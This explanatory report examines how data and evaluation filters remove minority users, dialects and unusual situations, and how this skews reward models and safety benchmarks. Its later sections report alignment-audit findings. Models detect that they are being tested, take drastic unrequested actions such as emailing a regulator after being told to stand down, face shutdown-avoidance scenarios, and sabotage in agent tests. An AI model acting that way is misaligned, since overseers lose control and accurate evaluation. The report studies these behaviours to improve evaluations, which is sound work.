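The most direct evidence comes from models that process images. According to *FineVision* (2025), Pouget and colleagues showed in 2024 that restricting image–text pairs to those with English captions harmed performance for underrepresented socioeconomic groups. The same restriction raised scores on Western-centred tests, so a developer who looked only at those tests would have seen an improvement. However, this filter selected by language, and its effect is weak evidence of how much harm a milder filter or a plausibility filter would do.

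Filtering can improve a model's overall performance. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) reports that a model given further training on text rated as educational consistently outperformed one given unfiltered text. But filtering doesn't always help. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found pre-training "surprisingly resilient" to low-quality text, and *FineVision* reports that the full dataset gave better average results than subsets filtered by a language model's quality ratings. Where a filter brings no benefit, a developer can keep the unusual pages with little downside beyond the extra computing.

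### How preference data loses minority views

Preference data passes through different filters. Annotators often disagree about which of two answers is better, and developers commonly treat disagreement as a sign of a bad example. For the test set in *Omni-Reward* (2025), a small group of PhD students judged the answers, and the researchers dropped the 15% of samples on which the students couldn't agree.

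Some disagreement is noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same answer 68% of the time. They were more consistent when they had first called one answer much better (74%) than when they had called it slightly better (59%). The researchers used only the strong preferences to test models. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found 44 cases in another dataset in which one person's scores for the same answer from the same model differed by 15 to 90 points.

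But disagreement can also come from different values or circumstances, as *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out. A 24-year-old widow who asks about dating again and compares two answers might find both unhelpful because they assume she is older. She might then mark one as slightly better, and a rule that keeps only strong preferences would drop her judgement.

Combining several people's votes has a stronger effect. Suppose 10% of annotators prefer answer B, and three annotators chosen at random judge the pair. B wins the majority vote 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If the developer keeps only unanimous verdicts, 73% of such pairs remain, and B is the preferred answer in only about one in 730 of them. The filter unintentionally removes nearly all evidence of a view that one in ten annotators holds.

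In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects trained models. They had 1,095 Americans and Germans rate chatbot answers on gender-related subjects, then trained seven small and medium-sized models on the toxicity ratings, which they combined in five ways.

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
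| Every rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | 0.229 |
| Majority rating | 0.158 |
| First person's rating | 0.146 |
| Only answers with full agreement | 0.039 |

The poor result for full agreement may be largely due to a lack of data, since raters disagreed on about 85% of the 1,761 answers, leaving roughly 260. A lack of data is a weaker explanation for the majority voting result, because averaging started from the same answers and did much better, although voting may have lost some answers to ties. The comparison suggests that dissenting ratings contain useful information, but it measured how toxic the models' answers were, not how well the models treated people with minority views.

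Another experiment shows that it matters whose ratings remain. Models trained on women's ratings produced slightly less toxic answers than models trained on an equal number of men's ratings, a difference of 0.035 on the same scale.

Developers can lose minority views before anyone rates an answer. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that OpenAI selected its data labellers partly by how often they agreed with its researchers. Synthetic annotators, models that choose between answers in place of people, can also create false agreement. Qwen3-4B gave identical ratings for all its personas on some moral dilemmas. Ten simulated annotators who behaved like that would agree every time without representing ten opinions, and an agreement filter would keep their choice between two answers as especially reliable.

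Some pipelines reverse a preference instead of deleting it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) checked the label on each pair of answers against two reward models, kept the label if both agreed with it, and otherwise swapped the preferred and rejected answers. People agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the swapped ones, so the method corrected many mistakes. But if a label recorded a real minority preference, most human checkers would also agree with the swap. The data would then contain the opposite of what the person wanted, which is worse than leaving the pair out.

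*DVMap* (2026) builds training data from values that people with the same demographic profile mostly share in the World Values Survey. This can correct a stereotype. In one example, an untrained model predicted that an educated, non-religious woman wouldn't care about making her parents proud, but the survey data indicated otherwise. But a woman with the same profile who really doesn't care would be missing from the training data, because she disagrees with most of her group.

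The method in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) does the reverse of a plausibility filter. To train a reward model for a minority group, it discards the group's preferences that a general reward model predicts and keeps those the model gets wrong, which leaves between a third and a half of the data. This preserves unusual preferences, but it also keeps careless clicks that contradict the general model, so the remaining data should have a higher proportion of errors.

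### Reward models and minority dialects

Even an unfiltered set of preferences can produce a reward model that ignores a minority. The usual model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the two answers' scores. If 90% of people prefer A, the fitted gap between the scores is ln 9, or about 2.2. Training a chatbot to earn high scores then favours A for everyone, unless the conversation reveals that the user belongs to the 10% and the reward model has learned what that group wants.

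In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested whether 17 reward models work as well in African American Language as in mainstream English. They used rules to translate 1,843 prompts and their paired answers into the dialect, then checked how often each model still gave the better answer the higher score. Accuracy fell for every model, by about four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one example, where a user asked for a partner's phone PIN, a model correctly favoured a refusal in mainstream English but favoured the answer that supplied a PIN when the question and answers were in the dialect.

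All 17 models also gave the translated answers lower scores than the originals. The translations may partly explain this, since speakers had rated text from one of the two rule systems as only moderately natural. On 2,365 pairs of texts by human writers, six models significantly favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language and two showed no clear preference. Those texts were mostly social media posts without prompts, though, while reward models normally score responses to prompts. The loss of accuracy is better evidence of a problem than the lower scores, but it was also measured on machine-translated text.

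When a prompt was in the dialect, the models still gave higher scores to replies in mainstream English. Users may not mind this. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect found a chatbot less desirable when it used the dialect. Misjudging which answer is safe or helpful is a more serious fault in a reward model than favouring mainstream replies.

Mire and colleagues found little African American Language in the datasets used to train reward models, and they suggest this may partly explain the models' lower accuracy on it. They didn't test this by retraining the models with more of it, so the cause remains uncertain. They also didn't show that filtering removed African American Language from the datasets, which may never have contained much.

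Minority opinions are harder to test than dialects because there is no correct answer to compare with. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found a correlation of 0.33 between reward models' scores and average human scores across all answers. Among the answers that divided people most, the correlation ranged from about zero to 0.38, depending on the measure of disagreement and the number of answers included. Reward models may be less reliable on disputed answers, but the evidence is mixed.

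### Filtering in several stages

A persona might have to pass a plausibility filter, then a quality check on its dialogue, and finally an agreement filter on the preference pair. Suppose a group makes up 2% of the data, and each stage accepts 60% of the group's examples and 97% of everyone else's. After the first stage, the group's share is (0.02 × 0.6) / (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.97), or 1.25%. Every later stage multiplies the group's odds by the same factor:

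odds after k stages = (0.02 / 0.98) × (0.6 / 0.97)ᵏ

| Stages | Group's share of the data | Group's original examples that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00% | 100% |
| 1 | 1.25% | 60% |
| 2 | 0.77% | 36% |
| 3 | 0.48% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.18% | 8% |

Three stages remove about 10% of the whole dataset but 78% of the group's examples. Each stage looks mild because it removes less than 4% of the data it receives.

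These acceptance rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that each stage rejects 40% of the remaining group members. If the second and third filters would reject only examples that the first has already removed, the share stays at 1.25%. Filters that run on similar models may well overlap like this. Lucy and colleagues acknowledge that developers combine filters in practice, but they tested their ten one at a time, so their results don't show the combined loss.

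The same arithmetic applies when a developer trains a model on filtered data, uses it to generate new data, and filters again. Each round starts from the reduced share left by the last. The generator may shrink the group further, as GPT-4o did with the rarer combinations in the Korean travel data.

Rare groups can also disappear by chance, without any filter. Suppose a group makes up 0.2% of a model's output, and each round of training samples 1,000 examples from it. The chance that a round contains nobody from the group is 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 13.5%. A model trained only on that round would have no examples of the group to learn from, though it might still produce members of the group by combining traits it has seen separately. Larger samples make it much less likely that a group is lost this way.

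In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues used the term "model collapse" for the gradual loss of information when models are trained on earlier models' output. They trained a small language model for several rounds, each time on text generated in the previous round, and it became worse at predicting real text. The decline was much smaller when they kept 10% of the original data in each round. They measured general performance, not the treatment of particular groups, and didn't use a plausibility filter.

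Original data also protects the group in the invented example. If half of each round's training data is the original, unfiltered set and the other half is filtered output from the latest model, the group's share settles at about 1.45%, which is still below 2%, instead of falling towards zero. Original data helps only if it included the group.

Removing the filter from the cycle isn't always better. *BhashaKritika* (2025), which describes a collection of synthetic text in Indian languages, reports that quality classifiers flagged 3.4% of the text overall but a disproportionate share of the Malayalam. The main reasons were repeated words and poor coherence, so the generator probably wrote bad Malayalam. Keeping that text would have raised the language's share of the data but taught the next model to write it badly.

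## What filtering does to safety and alignment evaluations

If a benchmark contains no users of a certain kind, its results include no direct evidence of how a model treats them. A model may still treat a group missing from its training data well by generalising from other people, but an evaluation can't make up for a missing group this way.

### How a missing group changes the score

A benchmark's failure rate is an average over its test users:

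F = Σ p_g f_g

Here p_g is the share of test users who belong to group g, and f_g is how often the model fails them. If a filter removes a group with share p and failure rate f, the benchmark's failure rate becomes

F′ = (F − pf) / (1 − p)

Filtering out a group of users lowers a model's measured failure rate, making the model look safer, if the model fails that group more often than it fails users on average. If it fails the group at the average rate, the result doesn't change. Suppose a model fails 60% of a group that makes up 2% of the test users, and 20% of everyone else. Its overall failure rate is 20.8% with the group and 20.0% without it, a difference that a developer could easily mistake for chance.

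Losing this group from the data can also change which of two models looks safer. Suppose a second model fails for 10% of the group and 20.5% of everyone else. Its overall failure rate is 20.3%, which is lower than the first model's, but without the group it rises to 20.5%, which is higher than the first model's.

*CompanionSafe* prompted GPT-4o to reject married school-age children, so if GPT-4o followed the prompt, none of the 1,300 test users is one. A married 12-year-old might ask a chatbot friend whether she has to obey her husband, and the benchmark can't show whether any of the ten models tested would answer safely. This gap in coverage isn't evidence of harm, because the models may treat her as well as they treat anyone else.

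On average, the ten models behaved unsafely in 9.8% of one-turn conversations and 28.1% of seven-turn ones. Liao and colleagues break these rates down by model, type of harm and conversation length, but not by the user's age or marital status. A model could therefore behave unsafely with most of the widowed users who passed the filter, and the reported rates would not show it.

Other gaps are unrelated to the plausibility filter. When GPT-4o chose the relevant attributes for each kind of harm, it kept gender identity only for hate speech. The personas in the other 12 tests have no stated gender identity, so the results can't show whether chatbots respond worse to transgender users who mention self-harm, for instance. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the model that played the users, also has a safety filter, which cut off 819 of the 52,000 conversations. Liao and colleagues excluded these from the results.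 Even if every lost seven-turn conversation had been unsafe, the average unsafe rate would have risen only to about 29.6%, but the losses could still be concentrated among a few kinds of distressed user.

### Small samples lose rare users too

A benchmark can miss a group by chance even if its filter is perfect. If a group makes up a share p of the candidates, the chance that a random sample of n personas contains none of its members is

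P(absent) = (1 − p)ⁿ

| Group's share of candidates | 100 personas | 300 personas | 1,000 personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 61% | 22% | 0.7% |
| 0.25%, after a filter has halved it | 78% | 47% | 8% |

*CompanionSafe* tests 13 kinds of harm with 100 personas each. A group with a 0.5% share would appear in about five of the 13 tests on average, or about three if filtering had halved its share.

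These are shares of the candidates, which can differ from shares of the population. *CompanionSafe* lists every combination of the selected values once, so before filtering, a young widow is as common among its candidates as a young wife. This makes rare people much easier to sample than in benchmarks that follow census proportions. *PERSONA*, for example, has 1,586 personas based on census data, so a group that makes up 0.5% of the population would have about eight members.

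For its much smaller human check, the developers had 80 people imitate 20 of the personas and compared their choices with those of language models playing the same personas. A random sample of 20 has a 90% chance of missing a group that makes up 0.5% of the total. The participants were also acting, so the check can show that people and models interpret a profile similarly, but not that either matches the person described.

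One member of a group isn't enough to test how a model treats that group. A model that fails 30% of the group's members has a 70% chance of passing a test with one member and a 6% chance of passing a test with eight.

### Simulated users compared with real ones

*τ*-bench tests how a customer-service agent handles requests such as returning an order or changing a flight, and a language model normally plays the customer. Two studies from 2026 used people instead.

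In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks when people played the customer. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. As a customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people, and 1% of its turns were short, compared with 29% for people. Simulated customers also tended to give all the necessary details at once and made fewer accusations when something went wrong. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode".

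Their participants were 18 to 80 years old, but they don't report separate results for older people or any other group. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, do. They recruited about 40 people for most groups and gave each person four of 18 retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. The tasks covered six levels of difficulty, based on how often the agent had succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer. They measured how far the simulation was off with

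error = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

where hᵢ and sᵢ are the agent's success rates with human and simulated customers at difficulty level i, and wᵢ is the share of the human attempts at that level.

| Participants | Age | Agent's success rate | Simulation error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, Standard American English | 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
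| US, Standard American English | 55+ | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 55+ | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India | 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya | 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The researchers picked three tasks at each level of simulated success from 0% to 100%, so the simulated customers' average success rate was 50% by design. That is close to the overall rate of 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English, but more than 10 points above the 39.4% rate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and nearly 17 points above the rate for those aged 55 and over.

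Some of the simulation error comes from how the researchers graded task difficulty. They counted a task as hardest if the agent failed it five times out of five, but the agent was probably unlucky on some of those tasks and would have done better on a second try, even with the same simulated customer. This inflates the error for every group, but it doesn't explain the differences between groups that drew on the same 18 tasks.

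Age made little difference to the agent's success rate among speakers of Standard American English. Among speakers of African American Vernacular English, the rate fell with age, though the oldest group had only 22 people. The dialect gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. They recruited only white speakers of Standard American English and only Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, so the study can't separate dialect from other differences between those groups. The differences in success rate between countries weren't statistically significant.

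All participants in one study rated their own English as at least proficient, so it doesn't cover people who struggle with the language. Neither study reports results for disabled users. Both asked people to play assigned customers, which tests how people communicate but not how an agent handles the participants' own unusual circumstances.

The automatic scoring is another weakness. Zhou and colleagues found that participants considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that *τ*-bench scored as failures. Some of the group differences could therefore come from the scoring, and not only from how well the agent served people.

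Safety test results can also depend heavily on which model plays the user. On a subset of *CompanionSafe*, three chatbots behaved unsafely in 18.7% of conversations when Gemini 3.8 Flash played the users and in 5.1% when GPT-4o mini played the same personas in the same scenarios. Liao and colleagues chose Gemini for the main test because it exposed the most failures.

They trained their guard model on the benchmark's simulated conversations and also tested it on real ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful replies it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, was 77 on simulated conversations, but 42 and 59 on two collections of real companion chats. The collections differ in their mix of harms and in how many conversations are harmful, so the drop can't be attributed to the missing users alone. On both collections, the guard still outperformed the model it was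 built from, which had the same instructions.

### Safety results for different users

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides the kind of breakdown that *CompanionSafe* lacks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played users who each had one of five psychological vulnerabilities and one of six aims, such as seeking reassurance or help with a risky plan. The researchers ran each of the 30 combinations three times with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. An LLM judge rated how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was on a scale from 1 to 10.

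Among vulnerable users, the nine chatbots' responses were rated most concerning for those with psychosis or mania, less concerning for those with depression or insecure attachment, and least concerning for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Psychologically healthy users with the same six aims got less concerning responses than the vulnerable users did. If an evaluator had dropped the users with psychosis and mania as implausible, the chatbots would have looked safer on average.

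Some of the risk depended on the combination of a user's condition and aim. Chatbots generally behaved well with users who had OCD, but less well when those users sought to depend on the chatbot or wanted help with something risky. A filter that removed users with OCD who had either aim would hide these results, even if it kept other users with OCD and other users with those aims.

The size of the effect also varied by chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was consistently safe and Grok 4 was concerning with most users, while the behavior of GPT-5 and several others depended more on the user. For this last group, an average is a poor guide to how a model will respond to a particular user.

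These results don't show how often chatbots harm real patients, because the simulated users were deliberately trying to provoke unsafe responses. But clinicians found most of the conversations believable, rating 44% of 488 exchanges as reading like genuine ones, 36% as broadly plausible, and only 1% as clearly artificial. If a developer used such ratings as a filter, removing only the clearly artificial exchanges would discard 1% of the data, while keeping only those that read as genuine would discard 56%.

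### Realism screening in automated audits

Alignment tests often involve unusual situations as well as unusual people. In automated audit tools such as Petri, an auditor model stages each test from a short description. It invents a setting, plays the other people in it and makes up the results of any software tools the tested model uses. A judge model then scores the transcript. Anthropic has used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, according to its *Donating open source Petri*.

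Evaluators want test settings to be realistic because models notice artificial ones. This adds to the wider loss of oversight described in the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, cite earlier work in which some models said they suspected a test in 17% to 21% of audits. In another study they cite, models judged Petri audits less realistic than real transcripts 95% of the time.

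Petri can filter for realism with a classifier that sends back implausible moves, and it can score realism with a judge that rates finished scenarios. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) averages that rating over three judges and uses it to compare audits without removing any.

The classifier reduced the rate at which Claude models voiced suspicion by a median of 37%. Rewriting the test descriptions by hand reduced it by 22%, and doing both reduced it by 47%. Most models misbehaved about as often as before, but several took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. Based on the transcripts, Anthropic thinks this is probably because the opportunities to misbehave now came later and among mundane details, and some models missed them. A lower score for drastic actions may therefore mean the model never engaged with the test. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier sometimes flags too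 much or too little, but doesn't report how often.

### Real conversations that look like tests

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) comes closest to testing whether realism judges reject unusual but real situations. The researchers showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs of transcripts, told it that one in each pair came from a test, and asked it to rank the two by realism. A transcript's realism win rate is the share of its pairings in which the judge ranks it as more realistic.

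In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 judged which of two transcripts was more realistic, when both were always real. Ten of the transcripts were coding sessions, ten contained harmful requests, and ten came from users in unusual or vulnerable situations. The last two groups were from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. An unbiased judge would give each group a win rate of about 50%, but Sonnet 4.5 ranked the coding sessions as the most realistic, the transcripts from unusual or vulnerable users second, and the harmful requests last.

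This is direct evidence that a model can mistake real conversations for tests, and that it does so more often for some kinds of conversation than others. The ranking is weaker evidence about vulnerable users. The experiment included no ordinary chats, so conversations with those users may have ranked below the coding sessions because they were chats. The gap between harmful requests and vulnerable users is easier to interpret because both groups came from the same collection, although each had only ten transcripts. The bias was also weaker when Gemini 3 Pro was the judge.

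The ranking doesn't give a false rejection rate, because the judge had to mark one transcript in every pair as less realistic. Kissane and colleagues also had Sonnet 4.5 rate single transcripts from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real). It confidently classified some real coding sessions and chats as tests, so a filter based on those ratings would have deleted them. But when Sonnet 4.5 and a smaller Claude model answered the opening messages of real harmful conversations, only about 1% of their responses expressed suspicion of a test.

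The win rate also has two technical problems. *Measuring eval awareness the realism win rate is fragile* reports that judges tend to favour whichever transcript comes second, and that win rates often make audits look more realistic than the same models' direct ratings do. Showing each pair in both orders corrects the order bias but not the gap between win rates and direct ratings.

Neither Anthropic nor Kissane and colleagues report running Petri's own classifier on real conversations, so its false rejection rate for unusual situations is unknown, as are those of the persona filters.

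### What more realistic audits leave out

Real materials can make a test more realistic without changing what it is about. Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), tool descriptions and code. In audits of whether a model cheats on coding tests, this raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%.

Adding the real materials left the win rate near zero in a scenario where the model learns that it will be shut down and can prevent it. Rewriting the scenario raised the rate to 15.0%, and then adding the materials raised it to 19.3%. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* similarly attributes the low realism of some chat audits to their harmful subject matter and the unnatural structure of the conversations, not to badly written prompts. An evaluator who selects scenarios for a high realism score therefore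 has a reason to favour ordinary ones.

Ahlqvist and colleagues tested the effect of optimising every move in an audit for realism. The auditor wrote four versions of each move, and a copy of the tested model criticised them and chose the one that looked most like real use. This raised the realism win rate for all four models, including from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. It also made the audits stray further from their assigned scenarios.

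GPT-5.5's score for concerning behaviour fell in the more realistic audits. Much of its original score had come from drastic actions such as emailing a regulator. It typically took them when it had documents proving wrongdoing, had been told bluntly to stand down and couldn't reach anyone else. The more realistic audits never created that situation, so GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through the usual channels. A real employee could face that situation, even if rarely, and the lower score doesn't show what GPT-5.5 would do in it.

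GPT-5.5's audits also strayed much further from their assigned scenarios than the other models' audits did, because of the criticisms GPT-5.5 gave as the critic. These took the purpose of the test into account only 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Claude Opus 4.8. In a small experiment with ten scenarios, GPT-5.5's audits strayed less when Opus 4.8 was the critic. Straying doesn't fully explain the lower score for concerning behaviour, because the score also fell in audits that judges rated as on topic. A relevance check therefore might not reveal that a trigger had disappeared.

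The other three models' scores for concerning behaviour rose. Sonnet 4.6 had refused harmful requests when the auditor made them openly, but sometimes went along when the harm was part of routine work or built up gradually. Greater realism therefore exposed some failures and hid others, and a change in the total score doesn't show which effect was larger. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite audits of Google's Gemini agents in which more realistic settings and fewer nudges to misbehave cut measured sabotage to almost zero. That result is similarly ambiguous, because the earlier tests may have exaggerated the problem, or the later ones may have left out the rare conditions that cause it.

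Evaluators can start from real data instead of asking a model what looks real. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) begins each audit with the transcript of a real coding session and continues from there, so the opening is realistic by definition. The transcripts come from a set of public, harmless sessions. Unusual situations appear only if somebody recorded them, however, and a small sample of sessions can miss even those.

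## Removing errors without removing unusual people

Developers have several ways to keep errors, such as a five-year-old accountant, out of their data without also losing unusual people, such as a young widow. Some are decades-old methods from statistical offices, and others come from recent work on personas. No single method suits every kind of data.

### Listing what can't happen

A developer can replace the model's judgement of plausibility with a short list of impossible combinations, such as "never married" with "husband", or a school-age child who works as a surgeon. A program deletes the records that match the list and keeps the rest. The same record always gets the same result, and anyone can read the list and object to an entry.

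The 170 attribute values in *CompanionSafe* make fewer than 14,000 pairs, so someone who spent five seconds on each could list the contradictory ones in about 20 hours. But this list would miss contradictions that involve three attributes, and it would keep every persona that is possible but extremely unlikely.

Real people can also end up on such a list. One hard edit for Scotland's census removes answers saying that someone under 17 drives to school or work. National Records of Scotland concedes that some of these answers may be genuine but removes them because the vast majority are errors. British law lets some disabled 16-year-olds drive a car, so the rule can delete correct answers from disabled teenagers in particular. National Records of Scotland publishes its hard and soft edits, so a researcher who studies those teenagers can find out about the rule.

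A developer can test a list of rules by running it on census microdata. When a respondent breaks a rule, either the record or the rule is wrong. Statistics Canada recommends analysing how often records fail edit rules, partly because the failures can reveal faults in the questionnaire.

### Keeping doubtful records

The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, advises its statisticians to investigate values that fail a soft edit. A flagged record stays in the file, so people who use the data later can run their analysis with and without it. But somebody has to do this work, and if everyone ignores the flags, the errors stay in the data.

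A "rare but possible" label can also control what a program does with the record. The Office for National Statistics' plans for the 2021 census allowed for soft rules, like Scotland's, that keep rare answers without copying them into other records. Persona developers could similarly keep a retired 30-year-old in the set but never show that profile to the generator as an example to imitate. Inoshita and Harada's filter had such a label, but they didn't test its effect.

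Another option is to give doubtful records less weight. Barcaroli (2016), in *The EUREDIT project*, describes a European comparison of editing methods that ran from 2000 to 2003. One method gives outliers a weight close to zero and ordinary values a weight close to one. Barcaroli points out that an outlier can be correct or an error, and that statisticians need to find both kinds but treat them differently.

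Weights can correct a headcount without correcting an average. In the invented survey of working nonagenarians, 10 records were real and 100 were typing errors. If an office knows from past checks that one in 11 such records is real, it can give each a weight of 1/11, which brings the weighted total to the correct 10. The average income is still roughly three times the true figure, because the real records and the errors have the same weight.

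Some of the methods Barcaroli describes set the cut-off to minimize the number of wrong decisions. For the nonagenarians, that means deleting all 110 records, because deleting them removes 10 real people while keeping them leaves 100 errors. An office that cares about small groups needs a different target, such as a maximum false rejection rate for each group.

### Checking with the person or another source

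Telling the 10 real workers from the 100 errors takes outside information. An online form can prompt people to confirm an odd answer on the spot, as the American Community Survey does for couples. An office can also compare the answer with another record, as Kreider and Lofquist did when they used Social Security files to find couples wrongly recorded as same-sex spouses. Comparing records works, but it requires confidential files that few companies can use. Contacting people again is slow and expensive.

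Developers can't ask an invented persona to confirm its details, but they can check census microdata for similar people. This is useful if they look up only the attributes that seem to conflict, such as age and marital status, because a full profile will rarely match anyone, even when it describes an ordinary person.

A match is good evidence that a combination is possible, but not proof, because survey errors can also create matches, as they probably did for married American minors. The lack of a match is weaker evidence that a combination is impossible. The Census Bureau's yearly public file covers about 1% of Americans, so a combination that 300 people share still has about a 5% chance of being absent (0.99³⁰⁰). A census also doesn't record mood or who provides emotional support, so it can't show whether many of the combinations in *CompanionSafe* are possible.

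### Choosing the attributes before the text

A language model asked to invent a nurse will often make the nurse a woman. *Tag-First* (Garrido-Muñoz, Martínez-Santiago and Montejo-Ráez, 2025) prevents this by having an ordinary program choose the attributes. The user lists the possible values and their probabilities, and the program draws a gender, an age, a job, a political orientation and so on for each persona. A language model then writes the description.

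This lets the user control how many people of each kind the program draws, but not how many remain after filtering. A language model next checks the personas for contradictions and "highly improbable combinations", and the system discards any persona with a problem, which could include a young widow. Garrido-Muñoz and colleagues don't report how many personas the system discarded before it reached 1,000.

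Another check discards a persona if the description states or implies fewer than 90% of the chosen attributes. This can catch cases where the model leaves out an awkward detail, such as a widow's age. But having the model rewrite the description, rather than discarding the persona, would keep the widow in the data.

The descriptions also contained some stereotypes. "Resilient" appeared 110 times for women and 45 for men, and "dynamic" appeared 297 times for women and 151 for men. Garrido-Muñoz and colleagues call the bias marginal because each word makes up a small share of all the adjectives.

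A developer could avoid a plausibility check by drawing whole rows from census microdata, since each row describes a respondent. This works only for attributes the census records, and it keeps the census's errors.

### Generators built to cover more people

In *Persona Generators*, researchers at Google DeepMind try to produce personas with every possible attitude instead of only the most common ones. They start from a short description, such as users of food delivery apps in London, and a language model turns this description into a questionnaire with two or three scales. The generator is a program that decides where each persona falls on those scales and has a model write the persona. A search process has another model repeatedly rewrite the program, and keeps the versions whose personas give the most varied answers to the questionnaire.

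The researchers measure coverage as the share of random points in the space of possible answers that have a persona nearby. They define "nearby" so that an ideally spread set of the same size would cover at least 99% of the points. With 25 personas, the best generator covered over 80% on questionnaires that the search hadn't used. The scores in the table are lower because they are for 100 personas, and the definition of "nearby" gets stricter as the set grows.

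| Source of the 100 personas | Coverage | Volume that the answers span |
|---|---|---|
| Best evolved generator | 59% | 0.68 |
| Generator rewritten once by Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% | 0.36 |
| Concordia, which invents formative memories | 42% | 0.16 |
| NVIDIA's American personas | 31% | 0.08 |
| A name and nothing else | 23% | 0.04 |

The comparison puts NVIDIA's set at a disadvantage because the set represents present-day Americans, while the test questionnaires included some about Viking warriors, the Salem witch trials and nomads in Mongolia.

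High coverage of answers doesn't guarantee coverage of attribute combinations. A set of personas could include every level of anxiety about losing a job without including a single widow under 25. The personas' descriptions can also contain the result being tested. One former electrician's profile gives his score for feeling threatened by AI as 0.91, and a model playing him then answers questions on that same scale. High coverage therefore partly shows that the model can follow a score it was given.

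Other tests are less circular. The evolved generators' personas told more varied jokes and had more varied reactions to a car crash, while the older generators' personas stayed polite even when a distracted driver had badly damaged their car. These measurements were noisier. The researchers also report that their populations matched real personality-test data better than personas designed to match human statistics did, so wider coverage doesn't have to make a population less realistic. The search takes a lot of computation because each candidate program must produce 1,000 personas for testing, and the main results come from a single run.

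The same paper shows how much a plausibility filter's effect can depend on the model that runs it. Three LLM judges rated 0.8%, 2.3% and 7.0% of the same 1,000 personas implausible. A developer would therefore delete 8, 23 or 70 personas, depending on which judge they used as a filter. The blandest of the comparison methods got the highest plausibility score, so a developer who selected for plausibility would have chosen that method.

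### How to audit a filter

Those three rates don't show which judge is right, because nobody knows which of the personas could exist, but an audit on real people would. Statistical offices already work this way. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Statistical Quality Standard C2* requires a plan for testing and monitoring every editing system. For the European comparison, EUREDIT promised in *The development and evaluation of new methods for editing and imputation* to provide clean datasets paired with versions that contain many types of error. Its *Scientific and Technical Approach* proposed scoring each method on the real errors it found, the wrong values it put in, the number of changes it made and how well it preserved the data's structure.

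An audit of a persona filter could go as follows.

1. Fix the model version, the prompt and the settings, since a change to any of them makes a different filter.
2. Collect records that are known to be genuine, for example because the people confirmed them or because two sources agree. Show the filter the same attributes, in the same wording, as it will see in use.
3. Sort the records by group and by rarity, meaning how many people in a large reference file share the combination. Include as many records of rare people as of common ones.
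4. Run the filter and calculate the false rejection rate for each group and each level of rarity.
5. Copy the records, put realistic errors into the copies, such as swapped digits or a tick in the wrong box, and run the filter again. Report the share it catches for each type of error, because some errors produce a perfectly ordinary person whom no filter could detect.
6. Repeat the test on the same records with other prompts, such as one that offers a "rare but possible" label.
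7. Publish the prompt, the rates and the profiles that the filter rejects in normal use.

The number of records depends on how precise the answer has to be. To estimate a false rejection rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

For a rate of 5% and a margin of two percentage points, this gives a sample size of 456, or about 460 to be safe. If the filter rejects none of the n records, the true rejection rate could still be above zero. The highest rate p that would produce no rejections at least 5% of the time is about 3/n, found by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

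| Aim | Genuine records needed |
|---|---|
| Estimate a rate of about 5% to within 2 points | About 460 |
| Estimate a rate of about 30% to within 5 points | About 320 |
| Show that the rate is below 5%, if there are no rejections | About 60 |
| Show that the rate is below 1%, if there are no rejections | About 300 |
| Have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 5% and 10% | About 430 in each of two groups |

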